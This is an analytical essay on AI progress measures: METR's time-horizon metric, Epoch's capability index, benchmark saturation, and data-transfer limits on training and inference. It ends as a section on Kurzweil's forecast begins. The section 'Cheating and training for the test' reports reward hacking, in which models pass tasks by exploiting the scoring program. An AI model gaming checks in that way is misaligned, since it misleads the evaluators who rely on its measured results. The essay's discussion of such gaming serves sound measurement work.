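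METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has about 30 staff in Berkeley, California. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that private philanthropies provide most of its funding and that the major AI companies give it free computing credits. Many people follow METR's chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling the chart "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

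### How METR computes a time horizon

METR expresses a model's time horizon in human working time, regardless of how long the model takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method. Experts in the relevant fields first attempt a set of software and research tasks that take from a second to many hours. METR uses the average time of the successful attempts as the task's length, or an estimate if nobody has succeeded.

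METR then runs the models on the same tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model makes about eight attempts at each task. It works through a scaffold, a program that carries out the model's commands on a computer and returns the results. For each model, METR fits a logistic regression, a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. One way to write the curve is

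p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^k

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* the time a skilled person needs, *h* the time horizon, and *k* a number that describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The left-hand side is the odds of success. When *t* equals *h* the odds are even, so *h* is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time.

The AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so k = ln 4 / ln(289/27), or about 0.58. With that value, doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by a third. The model should succeed at about 60% of tasks half as long as its 50% horizon and 40% of tasks twice as long. Because success declines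 gradually as tasks get longer, a model with a five-hour horizon will still fail at many one-hour tasks.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that the time a task takes people strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it, which gives METR an empirical reason to use length as a stand-in for difficulty. Models of that period almost always completed tasks that take people under four minutes and rarely completed those that take more than about four hours. They seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the skill needed for any single step.

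The last step is to plot the leading models' horizons on a logarithmic axis against their release dates. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

### The series since GPT-4

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The first five rows below come from that revision, and the last comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

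| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |

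In March 2026 METR corrected its modelling, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In May it added Claude Mythos Preview, for which it gave only a lower bound of 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the January tasks.

The doubling time for horizons depends on the starting year. METR's January figures give 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These rates equal yearly growth of 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold. Steady exponential growth would give roughly the same doubling time from any starting year, so growth appears to have sped up considerably.

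Some of that speed-up came from changing the set of tasks. With the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set made the trend steeper for the same models, lowering the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising GPT-5's by 55%. METR considers the new set an improvement but acknowledges that the trend is "somewhat sensitive to task composition".

Noise in the latest measurements makes the recent rate even harder to estimate. Assuming Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon is exactly one hour, the doubling time over the year between that model and Opus 4.6 was 57 days if Opus 4.6's true horizon is 66 hours, and 149 days if it is 5 hours. Lee quotes David Rein of METR as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," and concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real.

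The long-run trend is more certain than any single model's time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

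An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend line. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks. If the people who did the eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did the eight-minute tasks, the longer tasks would really be 120 times as long as the shorter ones, not 60 times. Models would then have covered 6.9 doublings instead of the 5.9 on the chart, and the true doubling time would be about 14% shorter.

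*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* puts growth in time horizons at roughly threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since. It attributes the change to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for answers that pass a check. Companies initially spent little on this training, so they could increase that spending quickly. Once it takes up a sizeable share of the total computing budget, it can grow only about as fast as the budget, so the essay predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Internet traffic had a similar burst of growth in the 1990s, when the public was coming online.

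The doubling time shows little sign of having shrunk further since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, describes METR's earlier chart as showing a doubling every four months and reports that METR's November update found some abilities still on an exponential path. Four months is well below the original seven but longer than the 89 days that METR calculated in January. A single increase in the growth rate fits the record better than a hyperbolic curve does.

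### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's tasks cover mainly software and research. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, into one scale. Not every model has taken every benchmark, and 60% on a hard one is worth more than 60% on an easy one. Exam boards have the same problem when they compare pupils who sat different papers, and Epoch uses a similar statistical method. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

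score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Epoch chooses the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores. Because some models have been tested on both old and new benchmarks, Epoch can put GPT-4 and its distant successors on the same scale even if they have hardly any tests in common.

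The formula uses only the difference between *C* and *D*, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch therefore has to fix two points by convention, and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5 is 20 points ahead on this scale, but calling it 15% more capable would be meaningless.

GPT-4 scored 125.8 on the ECI. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate. That analysis ended in December 2025, and a later one by Epoch, with data to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, scored 167. GPT-5 had scored 17 points less thirteen months earlier, so the gain was about 16 points a year. Growth in the ECI, like growth in the time horizon,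 appears to have sped up once, in 2024, and stayed fairly steady since.

### Curves that change shape with the scale

The table sets the two measures side by side for three models. The 40-minute horizon for o1 is from Lee.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 150.0 |

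On a linear scale, the time horizon curves sharply upwards. It rose by about 37 minutes in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1 and by 174 minutes in the eight months from o1 to GPT-5. The ECI rose in a nearly straight line, by 0.8 points a month over the first period and 1.0 over the second.

The two measures agree about the models. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR has tested, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. A steady yearly gain in ECI points therefore corresponds to a constant percentage growth in the time horizon. At 15 points a year, the time horizon doubles every four months. At the earlier rate of about 8 points a year, it doubles every seven and a half months, close to METR's original figure of seven months.

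In the ECI's formula, each additional point of capability multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor, so the index is a kind of logarithm of those odds. When the index rises at a steady rate, the odds grow exponentially.

Premise 2 of the tipping-point argument, that language models improve exponentially, therefore depends partly on the choice of scale. Time has a real zero and a real unit, so "the horizon doubled" has a definite meaning that "the ECI doubled" lacks. But that meaning concerns the length of tasks, and METR's data don't establish that a 16-hour task demands twice the ability of an eight-hour one. If test results only rank models, any rescaling of the axis that preserves the ranking fits them equally well, and rescaling can turn a straight line into an exponential or the reverse.

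A sudden break in a trend is better evidence of acceleration than the trend's overall shape, because smoothly rescaling the metric can change the shape but can't remove the break. Epoch's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* looked for such a break and found acceleration on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on a fourth, the machine-learning test WeirdML V2. Epoch suggests that companies had not aimed their reinforcement learning at that kind of test, but adds that there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A real acceleration could therefore have gone unnoticed.

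OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a third scale for comparing models. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text after pretraining, the first and broadest stage of its training. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5.2, from late 2025, differ little on this scale. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3 and became very large by GPT-6.2. Time horizons, however, grew fastest between 2023 and late 2025. The two measures differ because most of the gains in that period came after pretraining, when OpenAI taught its models to reason. Mowshowitz warns that differences in how models split text into pieces may distort the comparison, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement.

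### Benchmarks that run out

Most tests of language models report the percentage of correct answers, which cannot pass 100, so the scores cannot show unlimited growth even if the models' ability keeps rising. Suppose a model's odds of answering correctly triple every few months, starting from a score of 1%. Its scores will be 1, 3, 8, 21, 45, 71, 88, 96 and 99%. The gains grow to 26 points in the middle, then shrink to 3 at the end. Ability, as the ECI measures it, has risen by equal steps throughout, but someone who saw only the scores would see a take-off followed by a plateau.

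FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch, went from launch to saturation in 14 months. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems. In June 2026, Epoch issued a corrected version with 43 problems after finding errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers of FrontierMath. GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of the 43 (97.6%) that September, the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. It then solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, which means that better models can no longer score higher on it.

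Position on the curve also matters when comparing benchmarks. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) lists gains over roughly the first ten months of 2025. The best score rose from 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from over 100 fields, and from 75% to 85% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. The first gain is twice the second in percentage points, but in odds the first is more than sixfold and the second less than twofold. Neither number is the "true" rate at which science knowledge grew.

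The ECI avoids the ceiling by adding harder benchmarks as models near the top scores on the old ones. This works only while harder benchmarks exist and some models still fail them.

### Why capability is getting harder to measure

METR's limited supply of difficult tasks makes long time horizons hard to measure, although the metric has no upper limit. Fitting the curve to find the 50% point requires tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little data to constrain the upper end of its confidence interval.

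Of the 228 tasks in the January version, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. Increasing the number of long tasks from 14 to 31 reduced the upper bound for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But adding long tasks takes a lot of expert time, since a single attempt at an eight-hour task takes a full working day and a month-long task would take a month. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that most of the tasks behind the original calculation had taken people eight hours or less.

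On 20 November 2026 METR published a larger update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Two weeks earlier, it had published a separate study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For the update's new time-horizon plot, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set. It also added more open-ended tasks, including some that require the kind of judgment used in AI research.

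Models did much worse on the judgment tasks than on coding. In one task, they had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers rated the designs and, according to Newsroom America, found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

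Long programming tasks are hard to measure because timing them may take weeks, though a computer can still check the results. Open-ended tasks, such as designing a good experiment, are hard to measure because an expert has to read each answer, experts may disagree, and METR can collect only so many ratings. Reinforcement learning also works best where a computer can check the answer, so models have improved fastest in the fields that are easiest to test. Epoch warned in its study of acceleration that the speed-up it found might not extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify. The November results on judgment give that warning some support, but they cover only one point in time, so models could be weak at judgment and still be improving at it quickly.

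### The 50% success bar

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus considers 50% success too low a bar. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written after METR's May 2026 results, he argued that the main problem with generative AI is reliability, which a chart based on 50% success does not address. He also disputed that Mythos had "broken" the chart, since models still have plenty of room to improve on METR's tasks at 80% or 95% success.

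METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is far lower than the 50% horizon and can move differently over short periods. Opus 4.5 set a record at 50% in 2025, but its 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as that of older models. A few months later, according to Naam, Mythos reached 4 hours at 80%. The 50% horizon was nearly eleven times as long as the 80% horizon for Opus 4.5, and at least four times as long for Mythos.

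Kwa and colleagues prefer 50% because adding or removing a single task can move the estimate a great deal when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. The formula shows how far it might move. With the slope for Opus 4.5, it gives a 95% horizon of just under 2 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds. The 99% figure can't be taken literally, because two faulty tasks in a hundred would be enough to keep a perfect model below 99%. Marcus is right that people who want to hand over work need the higher success rates, but METR's data provide little information about horizons at those rates.

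The choice of bar matters less for the tipping-point argument than for everyday use. If *k* stays the same from one model to the next, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so both take the same time to double. Their growth rates differ only when *k* changes.

### Cheating and training for the test

A model can also pass a task without doing it, for instance by exploiting the scoring program. Researchers call this reward hacking. Whoever runs the test must decide whether to count it as a success, a failure or no attempt.

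Counting cheating as failure can greatly reduce a model's measured horizon. Suppose a fifth of a model's passes at its 50% horizon come from cheating. If METR counts them as failures, success at that length drops to 40%. For a model with the slope of Opus 4.5, 40% is also the success rate at twice the horizon. So if the odds fall in the same proportion at every length, the horizon halves, a loss equal to four months of progress. If newer models cheat more often than older ones, the rule also affects the doubling time. METR responded in January by repairing or removing tasks that were easy to cheat on, had confusing descriptions, or had faulty scoring.

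Companies might also raise their scores by training on material that resembles the test tasks. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the original set contained only six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, most of them from cybersecurity contests. It suggests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all of them because Anthropic was cautious about teaching hacking skills at the time. A less cautious company could have trained its model on such contests and gained a longer time horizon without making it better at software in general. The tasks added in 2026 make this harder because each task now carries less weight.

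Marcus also questions what the chart measures, because he thinks much of the recent gain came from tools around the language model, such as programs that run and check its code. METR ran the old tasks on two evaluation systems, which provides a small test of how much the surrounding software matters. From the first system to the second, the horizon of o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164, while that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly changed. METR found that o3 scored significantly higher on the first system, so the surrounding software has some effect, but these differences are much smaller than the growth since GPT-4. They don't settle Marcus's point, because the models had tools on both systems.

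### Tidy tasks and real work

Lee's more general objection applies to most benchmarks. Test tasks are well defined and self-contained, and a computer can check them. At work, tasks depend on one another, goals shift, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good. When METR first published the chart in 2025, it similarly wrote that models could not reliably handle even fairly low-skill office work, such as assisting an executive remotely.

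METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tested whether the trend extends beyond METR's own tasks by applying the same method, with rougher data, to other benchmarks, including computer use and self-driving. The horizons differed more than a hundredfold between fields, and self-driving improved more slowly than software. A 16-hour horizon measured on METR's tasks therefore applies only to similar tasks.

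Since September 2026, AI companies' internal data have allowed a direct comparison with real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often its coding agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, complete the company's own research tasks. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

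Naam concludes from the company data that the famous charts are wrong about real work. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and at about nine minutes at Google. The ECI would predict horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap was foreseeable because METR timed generally skilled programmers. A specialist who already knows the project may be up to ten times faster, so the same work counts as a much shorter task inside a company. Even a tenfold difference in speed leaves a factor of three or four unexplained. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

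OpenAI's percentages support him about the 80% horizon, but they show much faster growth in the 50% horizon. METR's formula has two unknowns, *h* and *k*, and OpenAI's two ranges of task length are just enough to solve for them. If each range stands for a single task at its logarithmic midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours), the 50% horizon rose from about 51 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October. It doubled every five months, which is close to METR's rate. The 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16, because *k* fell from 1.0 to 0.66. The calculation is rough, particularly at 80%, where it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data. If it is right, OpenAI's agents became much better at sometimes finishing tasks that take several hours, but hardly more reliable on tasks of about 15 minutes.

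## How data transfer and language models are connected

In the tipping-point argument, faster data transfer and better language models are two signs of the same approaching change. How they are related determines whether they count as separate pieces of evidence.

### Why rising series correlate

Any two quantities that rise steadily will correlate closely, even if they are unrelated. If both grow exponentially, their logarithms are straight lines over time and have a correlation of exactly 1, even if one quantity grows by 2% a year and the other by 200%.

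The statistician Udny Yule published a well-known example of a misleading correlation in 1926. Between 1866 and 1911, the death rate in England and Wales fell, and so did the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England. The correlation was 0.95, though nobody thinks church weddings affected the death rate. In 1974 the economists Clive Granger and Paul Newbold showed that unrelated series can appear related even without a steady trend. They generated pairs of independent random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. A standard significance test, which should give a false alarm 5% of the time, gave one for about three-quarters of the pairs.

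Comparing growth rates is a better check. If faster public networks drove model progress, network growth should have sped up before model progress did. But internet traffic grew fastest in the 1990s, and international capacity was growing steadily when models' time horizons began to grow faster around 2024. A few years of model data can't rule out a long delay between the two, but they don't support a close connection.

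A real connection would also weaken the argument in one respect, because the second trend would then partly follow from the first. Suppose each trend is three times as likely to appear if a tipping point is near as if it isn't. Two independent trends would multiply the odds of a tipping point by nine, but if one followed entirely from the other, the odds would only triple. If steady exponential growth is just as likely without a tipping point, neither trend changes the odds, and adding more such trends wouldn't change them either.

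### Text and customers from the public internet

The internet supplied the text that made large language models possible. For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed web text that the nonprofit Common Crawl had gathered, and kept 570 gigabytes after filtering. A household with a gigabit connection could download the filtered text in 76 minutes. The models depended mainly on a very large number of people writing online, and much slower links would have been enough to collect what they wrote.

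The same is true of the customers who now help to pay for the models. Someone reading 250 words a minute takes in about 25 characters, or 200 bits, a second. The 300-bit-per-second modem that Nielsen used in 1984 could have delivered a chatbot's answers as fast as he could read them. Images and video need much faster connections. For text, the spread of connections to billions of people has made a great deal of difference, while the growth in speed that Nielsen's law describes has made little.

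### Exchanging updates between chips

Data transfer rates matter much more inside the data centre. Companies train a large model on tens of thousands of chips at once. In the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes different text. At each step, every copy calculates its own updates to the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The chips must exchange and average these updates before the next step to keep the copies identical.

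If a model has a trillion parameters and the update to each takes up 2 bytes, the updates total 2 terabytes. That is 16,000 gigabits, so a 400-gigabit-per-second link needs 40 seconds to carry them once. Averaging the updates across participants takes about twice as long, because the network has to gather partial sums and then distribute the finished ones. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, show that each of *N* participants must receive at least 2(N − 1)/N numbers for every number they average, which is close to 2 when *N* is large. The exchange therefore takes about 80 seconds.

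The calculation itself is much quicker. Suppose each step covers 4 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and the company has 16,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, about half the peak speed of Nvidia's H100. Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter per token, or 2.4 × 10¹⁹ per step, which the chips complete in 1.5 seconds. If the chips then waited 80 seconds for the updates, they would be idle 98% of the time.

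Splitting each copy of the model across 1,000 chips solves most of this problem. Each chip then holds a thousandth of the parameters and exchanges only 2 gigabytes of updates with the chips that hold the same part of the other 15 copies. These exchanges run at the same time over separate links, so the exchange time falls from 80 seconds to 0.08, about a twentieth of the calculation time.

But the split creates new traffic, because chips that share a layer of the model have to combine partial results several times within each step. Companies therefore place these chips close together on faster connections. According to GMI Cloud's *How to Evaluate AI Inference Platform Performance in 2026*, which quotes Nvidia's data sheets, an H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with its neighbours, counting both directions. That is 3,600 gigabits a second each way, nine times the rate of the link in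 the example.

Chips that hold different layers exchange less data but have to wait for one another's results. With *p* stages and *m* batches of text, the chips in a simple schedule are idle for (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m) of the time. Eight stages are idle 88% of the time with one batch, and 18% of the time if that batch is split into 32 smaller ones. Newer schedules can remove nearly all of this waiting by filling the gaps with calculations that no other stage needs yet.

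### Why memory limits the speed of text

After training, a language model produces text one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the active parameters from memory. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move from memory to the arithmetic units, therefore limits how fast the model can generate text.

To generate each token in a single conversation, a chip running a language model with 70 billion one-byte parameters must read all 70 gigabytes from memory. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100, 4.8 for the H200 and 8 for the B200, which allows at most 48, 69 and 114 tokens per second. The H100's arithmetic units could handle about 14,000 tokens per second, so a single conversation would keep them busy only 0.3% of the time.

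Serving many users together helps because the chip can read the parameters once and use them for everyone. By this calculation, the H100 spends equal time reading memory and doing arithmetic at about 300 simultaneous conversations. But the chip must also read a separate cache of earlier results for each conversation, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these caches can be about as large as the model. The review concludes that future gains will come "more from moving data less than from adding FLOPS" (arithmetic speed).

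Measurements support this account. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compares BERT-Base, which processes a whole text at once, with GPT-2, which generates text token by token. These two older models have similar designs and do similar amounts of arithmetic, but GPT-2 took much longer at every text length because it had to fetch far more data from memory. Nvidia's H200 chip has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but 43% more memory bandwidth and 76% more memory, and Nvidia reports that it runs one 70-billion-parameter model up to 1.9 times as fast. The extra bandwidth alone would make it about 1.4 times as fast, and the larger memory probably accounts for the rest.

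A company can combine the bandwidth of several chips by spreading a model across them, but then the chips must communicate for every token. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the maximum speed of text generation rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so eight times the bandwidth would only double the speed. This limit matters more for reasoning models and agents, which may write thousands of tokens before they finish a task, than for a chatbot with a human reader.

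### Bandwidth against computing speed

In 1995 the computer scientists William Wulf and Sally McKee predicted a "memory wall". Processors and memory were both improving exponentially but at different rates, and, as they put it, "the difference between diverging exponentials also grows exponentially." Gholami and colleagues found that over 20 years the peak speed of server hardware rose 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth 100-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 30-fold.

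The table converts these figures to yearly growth and adds two later comparisons. The second row covers whole Nvidia servers and the network between them. The third covers single chips. Its computing and memory figures come from *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an analysis by the investor Wing VC. Its link speeds come from Nvidia's specifications. Nvidia lists 600 gigabytes per second for the A100 and 3,600 for Rubin, its 2026 chip.

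| Comparison | Computing speed | Memory bandwidth | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server hardware, 20 years from the late 1990s | 73% | 26% | 18% |
| Nvidia servers, V100 to H100, 2017–2022 | 51% | 30% | 52% |
| Nvidia chips, A100 to Rubin, 2020–2026 | 96% | 49% | 35% |

Memory bandwidth grew more slowly than computing speed in every comparison, so the imbalance has widened. The network between servers kept pace from 2017 to 2022, partly because Nvidia doubled the number of network links per server. The 96% in the last row overstates the gain in computing, because newer chips reach their top speeds with shorter, less precise numbers. Shorter numbers also reduce the bytes to move, which eases the memory problem somewhat.

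Growth in memory bandwidth appears to have sped up, from 26% a year to 49%. This is the clearest acceleration in any data transfer rate since the 1990s. The ordinary explanation is that Nvidia now builds a "chip" from two large pieces of silicon and surrounds it with more memory, and buyers pay for both. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, high-bandwidth memory rose from about half of the cost of AI chip components at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025.

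Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million terabytes per second, about 300,000 times the rate of global internet traffic, and that this total is growing 4.1-fold a year. The comparison is between the chips' maximum rate and the internet's actual use, and the data in the chips travel only a very short distance. The growth rate depends mostly on how many chips companies buy. Epoch AI calculated the total by multiplying shipments by the bandwidth of each chip, so if bandwidth per chip grows by about 50% a year, the number of chips must grow 2.7-fold a year.

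### Limits on very large training runs

The need to move data could eventually limit the size of a training run. In the example above, 16 copies of the model took 1.5 seconds to calculate a step and 0.08 seconds to exchange updates. With 320 copies sharing the same 4 million tokens, the calculation would take only 0.075 seconds, but the exchange would still take 0.08. Adding more chips would then mostly add idle time. Processing more tokens per step would make the calculation take longer than the exchange again, but beyond a certain number, called the critical batch size, extra tokens barely improve the update.

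Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a model of these constraints for three-month training runs. They estimated that chips would start to lose efficiency at about 10²⁸ operations with ordinary networks, and at about 10³⁰ with the best available links between servers. Faster chips do not necessarily raise the threshold. The model gives about 3 × 10²⁸ for servers with Nvidia's A100 and about 2 × 10²⁸ for those with the H100, because computing speed more than tripled between the two chips while network bandwidth only doubled.

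Past the threshold, training can still grow, but each chip does less useful work. In one typical case, efficiency is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of chips, so eight times as many chips do four times as much work. Latency, the delay before any data arrive, sets a firmer limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a model with 100 blocks of layers, each of which requires four consecutive operations per training step, and a minimum delay of 9 microseconds per operation. Each step then takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, which allows about 2.2 billion steps in three months. At 4 million tokens per step, that is 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough for a model of 430 trillion parameters by a common rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ arithmetic operations. More chips could not raise this limit, because the steps have to happen one after another.

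According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and training compute grows about fivefold a year. The 10²⁸ threshold is 20 times higher, so at that pace a run would reach it less than two years after Grok 4's release in July 2025. Companies disclose little about newer models, and some may already be closer. Epoch does not appear to have revised the threshold, which is uncertain by a factor of 10 to 100. If the critical batch size grows as quickly as some researchers have reported, the threshold could be about a thousand times higher. The estimate is therefore a reason to expect rising costs in the next few years, but it does not establish when scaling must end.

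### Donoho's reproducibility singularity

Data transfer may also have aided the development of language models by helping researchers share their work. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the Stanford University statistician Donoho (2023) argued that this sharing explains what people mistake for an AI singularity. He pointed to three practices that had become almost effortless: sharing data, sharing code that anyone can rerun, and competing on a common task with a public score. In fields that adopted all three, a researcher could rerun and modify another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it. Networks and cloud computing, built largely for smartphones, made this possible.

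Kurzweil charted the shrinking time between notable events, and Donoho treated a singularity as the point when that time reaches zero. He applied the idea to the time a researcher needs to reproduce a result, which had fallen almost to zero, and concluded that machine learning had reached a "reproducibility singularity". He thought other methods could have produced similar progress without the specific designs behind today's models.

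Donoho's examples show that easy sharing helps good methods spread. Seurat, a program for analysing gene activity in single cells, became standard in its field very quickly, and he thinks it won because it was easier to rerun than its competitors. But another of his examples suggests that sharing is not enough. The protein-prediction contest CASP, by his account, followed all three practices for three decades and brought gradual improvement until DeepMind entered with "overwhelming computational resources" and won.

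The thesis also describes a gain that a field can make only once, because the time needed to reproduce a result can't fall below zero. After a field has removed the obstacles, progress might continue at the higher rate, but it would need another cause to keep accelerating.

Donoho acknowledged that most leading AI companies had stopped sharing, but expected open research to narrow the gap. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best models with downloadable parameters trailed the best closed ones by four months from January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. The short delay fits his view that discoveries spread quickly, though the gap had not been narrowing. Many of the downloadable models also fall short of his standard because their makers publish the parameters without the training data.

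### Logarithmic returns to scale

Donoho's argument about larger models does not depend on his thesis about sharing. He argued that performance improves only with the logarithm of the resources used, or at best according to a power law with an exponent close to zero. With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same number of points. With a power law whose exponent is 0.05, each tenfold increase cuts the error by 11%, and halving the error takes about a million times the resources. He concluded that costs could not rise another hundredfold and that brute-force scaling was unlikely to produce the kind of gains in the next decade that it had in the last.

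The logarithmic pattern has held up fairly well, at least on the ECI. The computing used in training runs grows about fivefold a year and the ECI rises by about 15 points a year, so a tenfold increase in computing goes with a rise of roughly 21 points. Better training methods account for some of that rise, so the effect of computing alone is smaller. But when computing grows exponentially, logarithmic returns still produce a steady rise in the ECI, and the time horizon doubles regularly along with it.

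The economic forecast looks weaker so far. Epoch AI reported that by June 2026, capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since GPT-4's release, and that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. But Donoho's decade runs until 2033, and a fourfold rise in spending is far below the hundredfold increase he thought impossible.

### Sign, cause or brake

Public networks contributed to the rise of language models by bringing people, text and researchers together, but the current growth of these networks is not a sign of acceleration. Inside data centres, faster links let companies use more chips on one model, while slow memory leaves some of the chips' computing power idle. Progress therefore depends on data transfer inside data centres and slows where that transfer lags behind computing.

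Data transfer seems to have become less of a bottleneck recently. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, measured by an index that includes memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity alone grew 2.6-fold. Easing a bottleneck can speed up progress for a while, but computing power then becomes the limit again. Its supply shows no sign of runaway growth. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than during the surge of 2023.

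## Fitting curves to find a date

To get a date from a past growth rate, a forecaster has to choose a formula, extend it beyond the data and decide which point on the curve counts as the singularity. The date depends largely on the formula. A hyperbola goes to infinity at a specific date, but an exponential never does, so a forecaster using one also has to choose a threshold.

### Kurzweil's calculation of 2045

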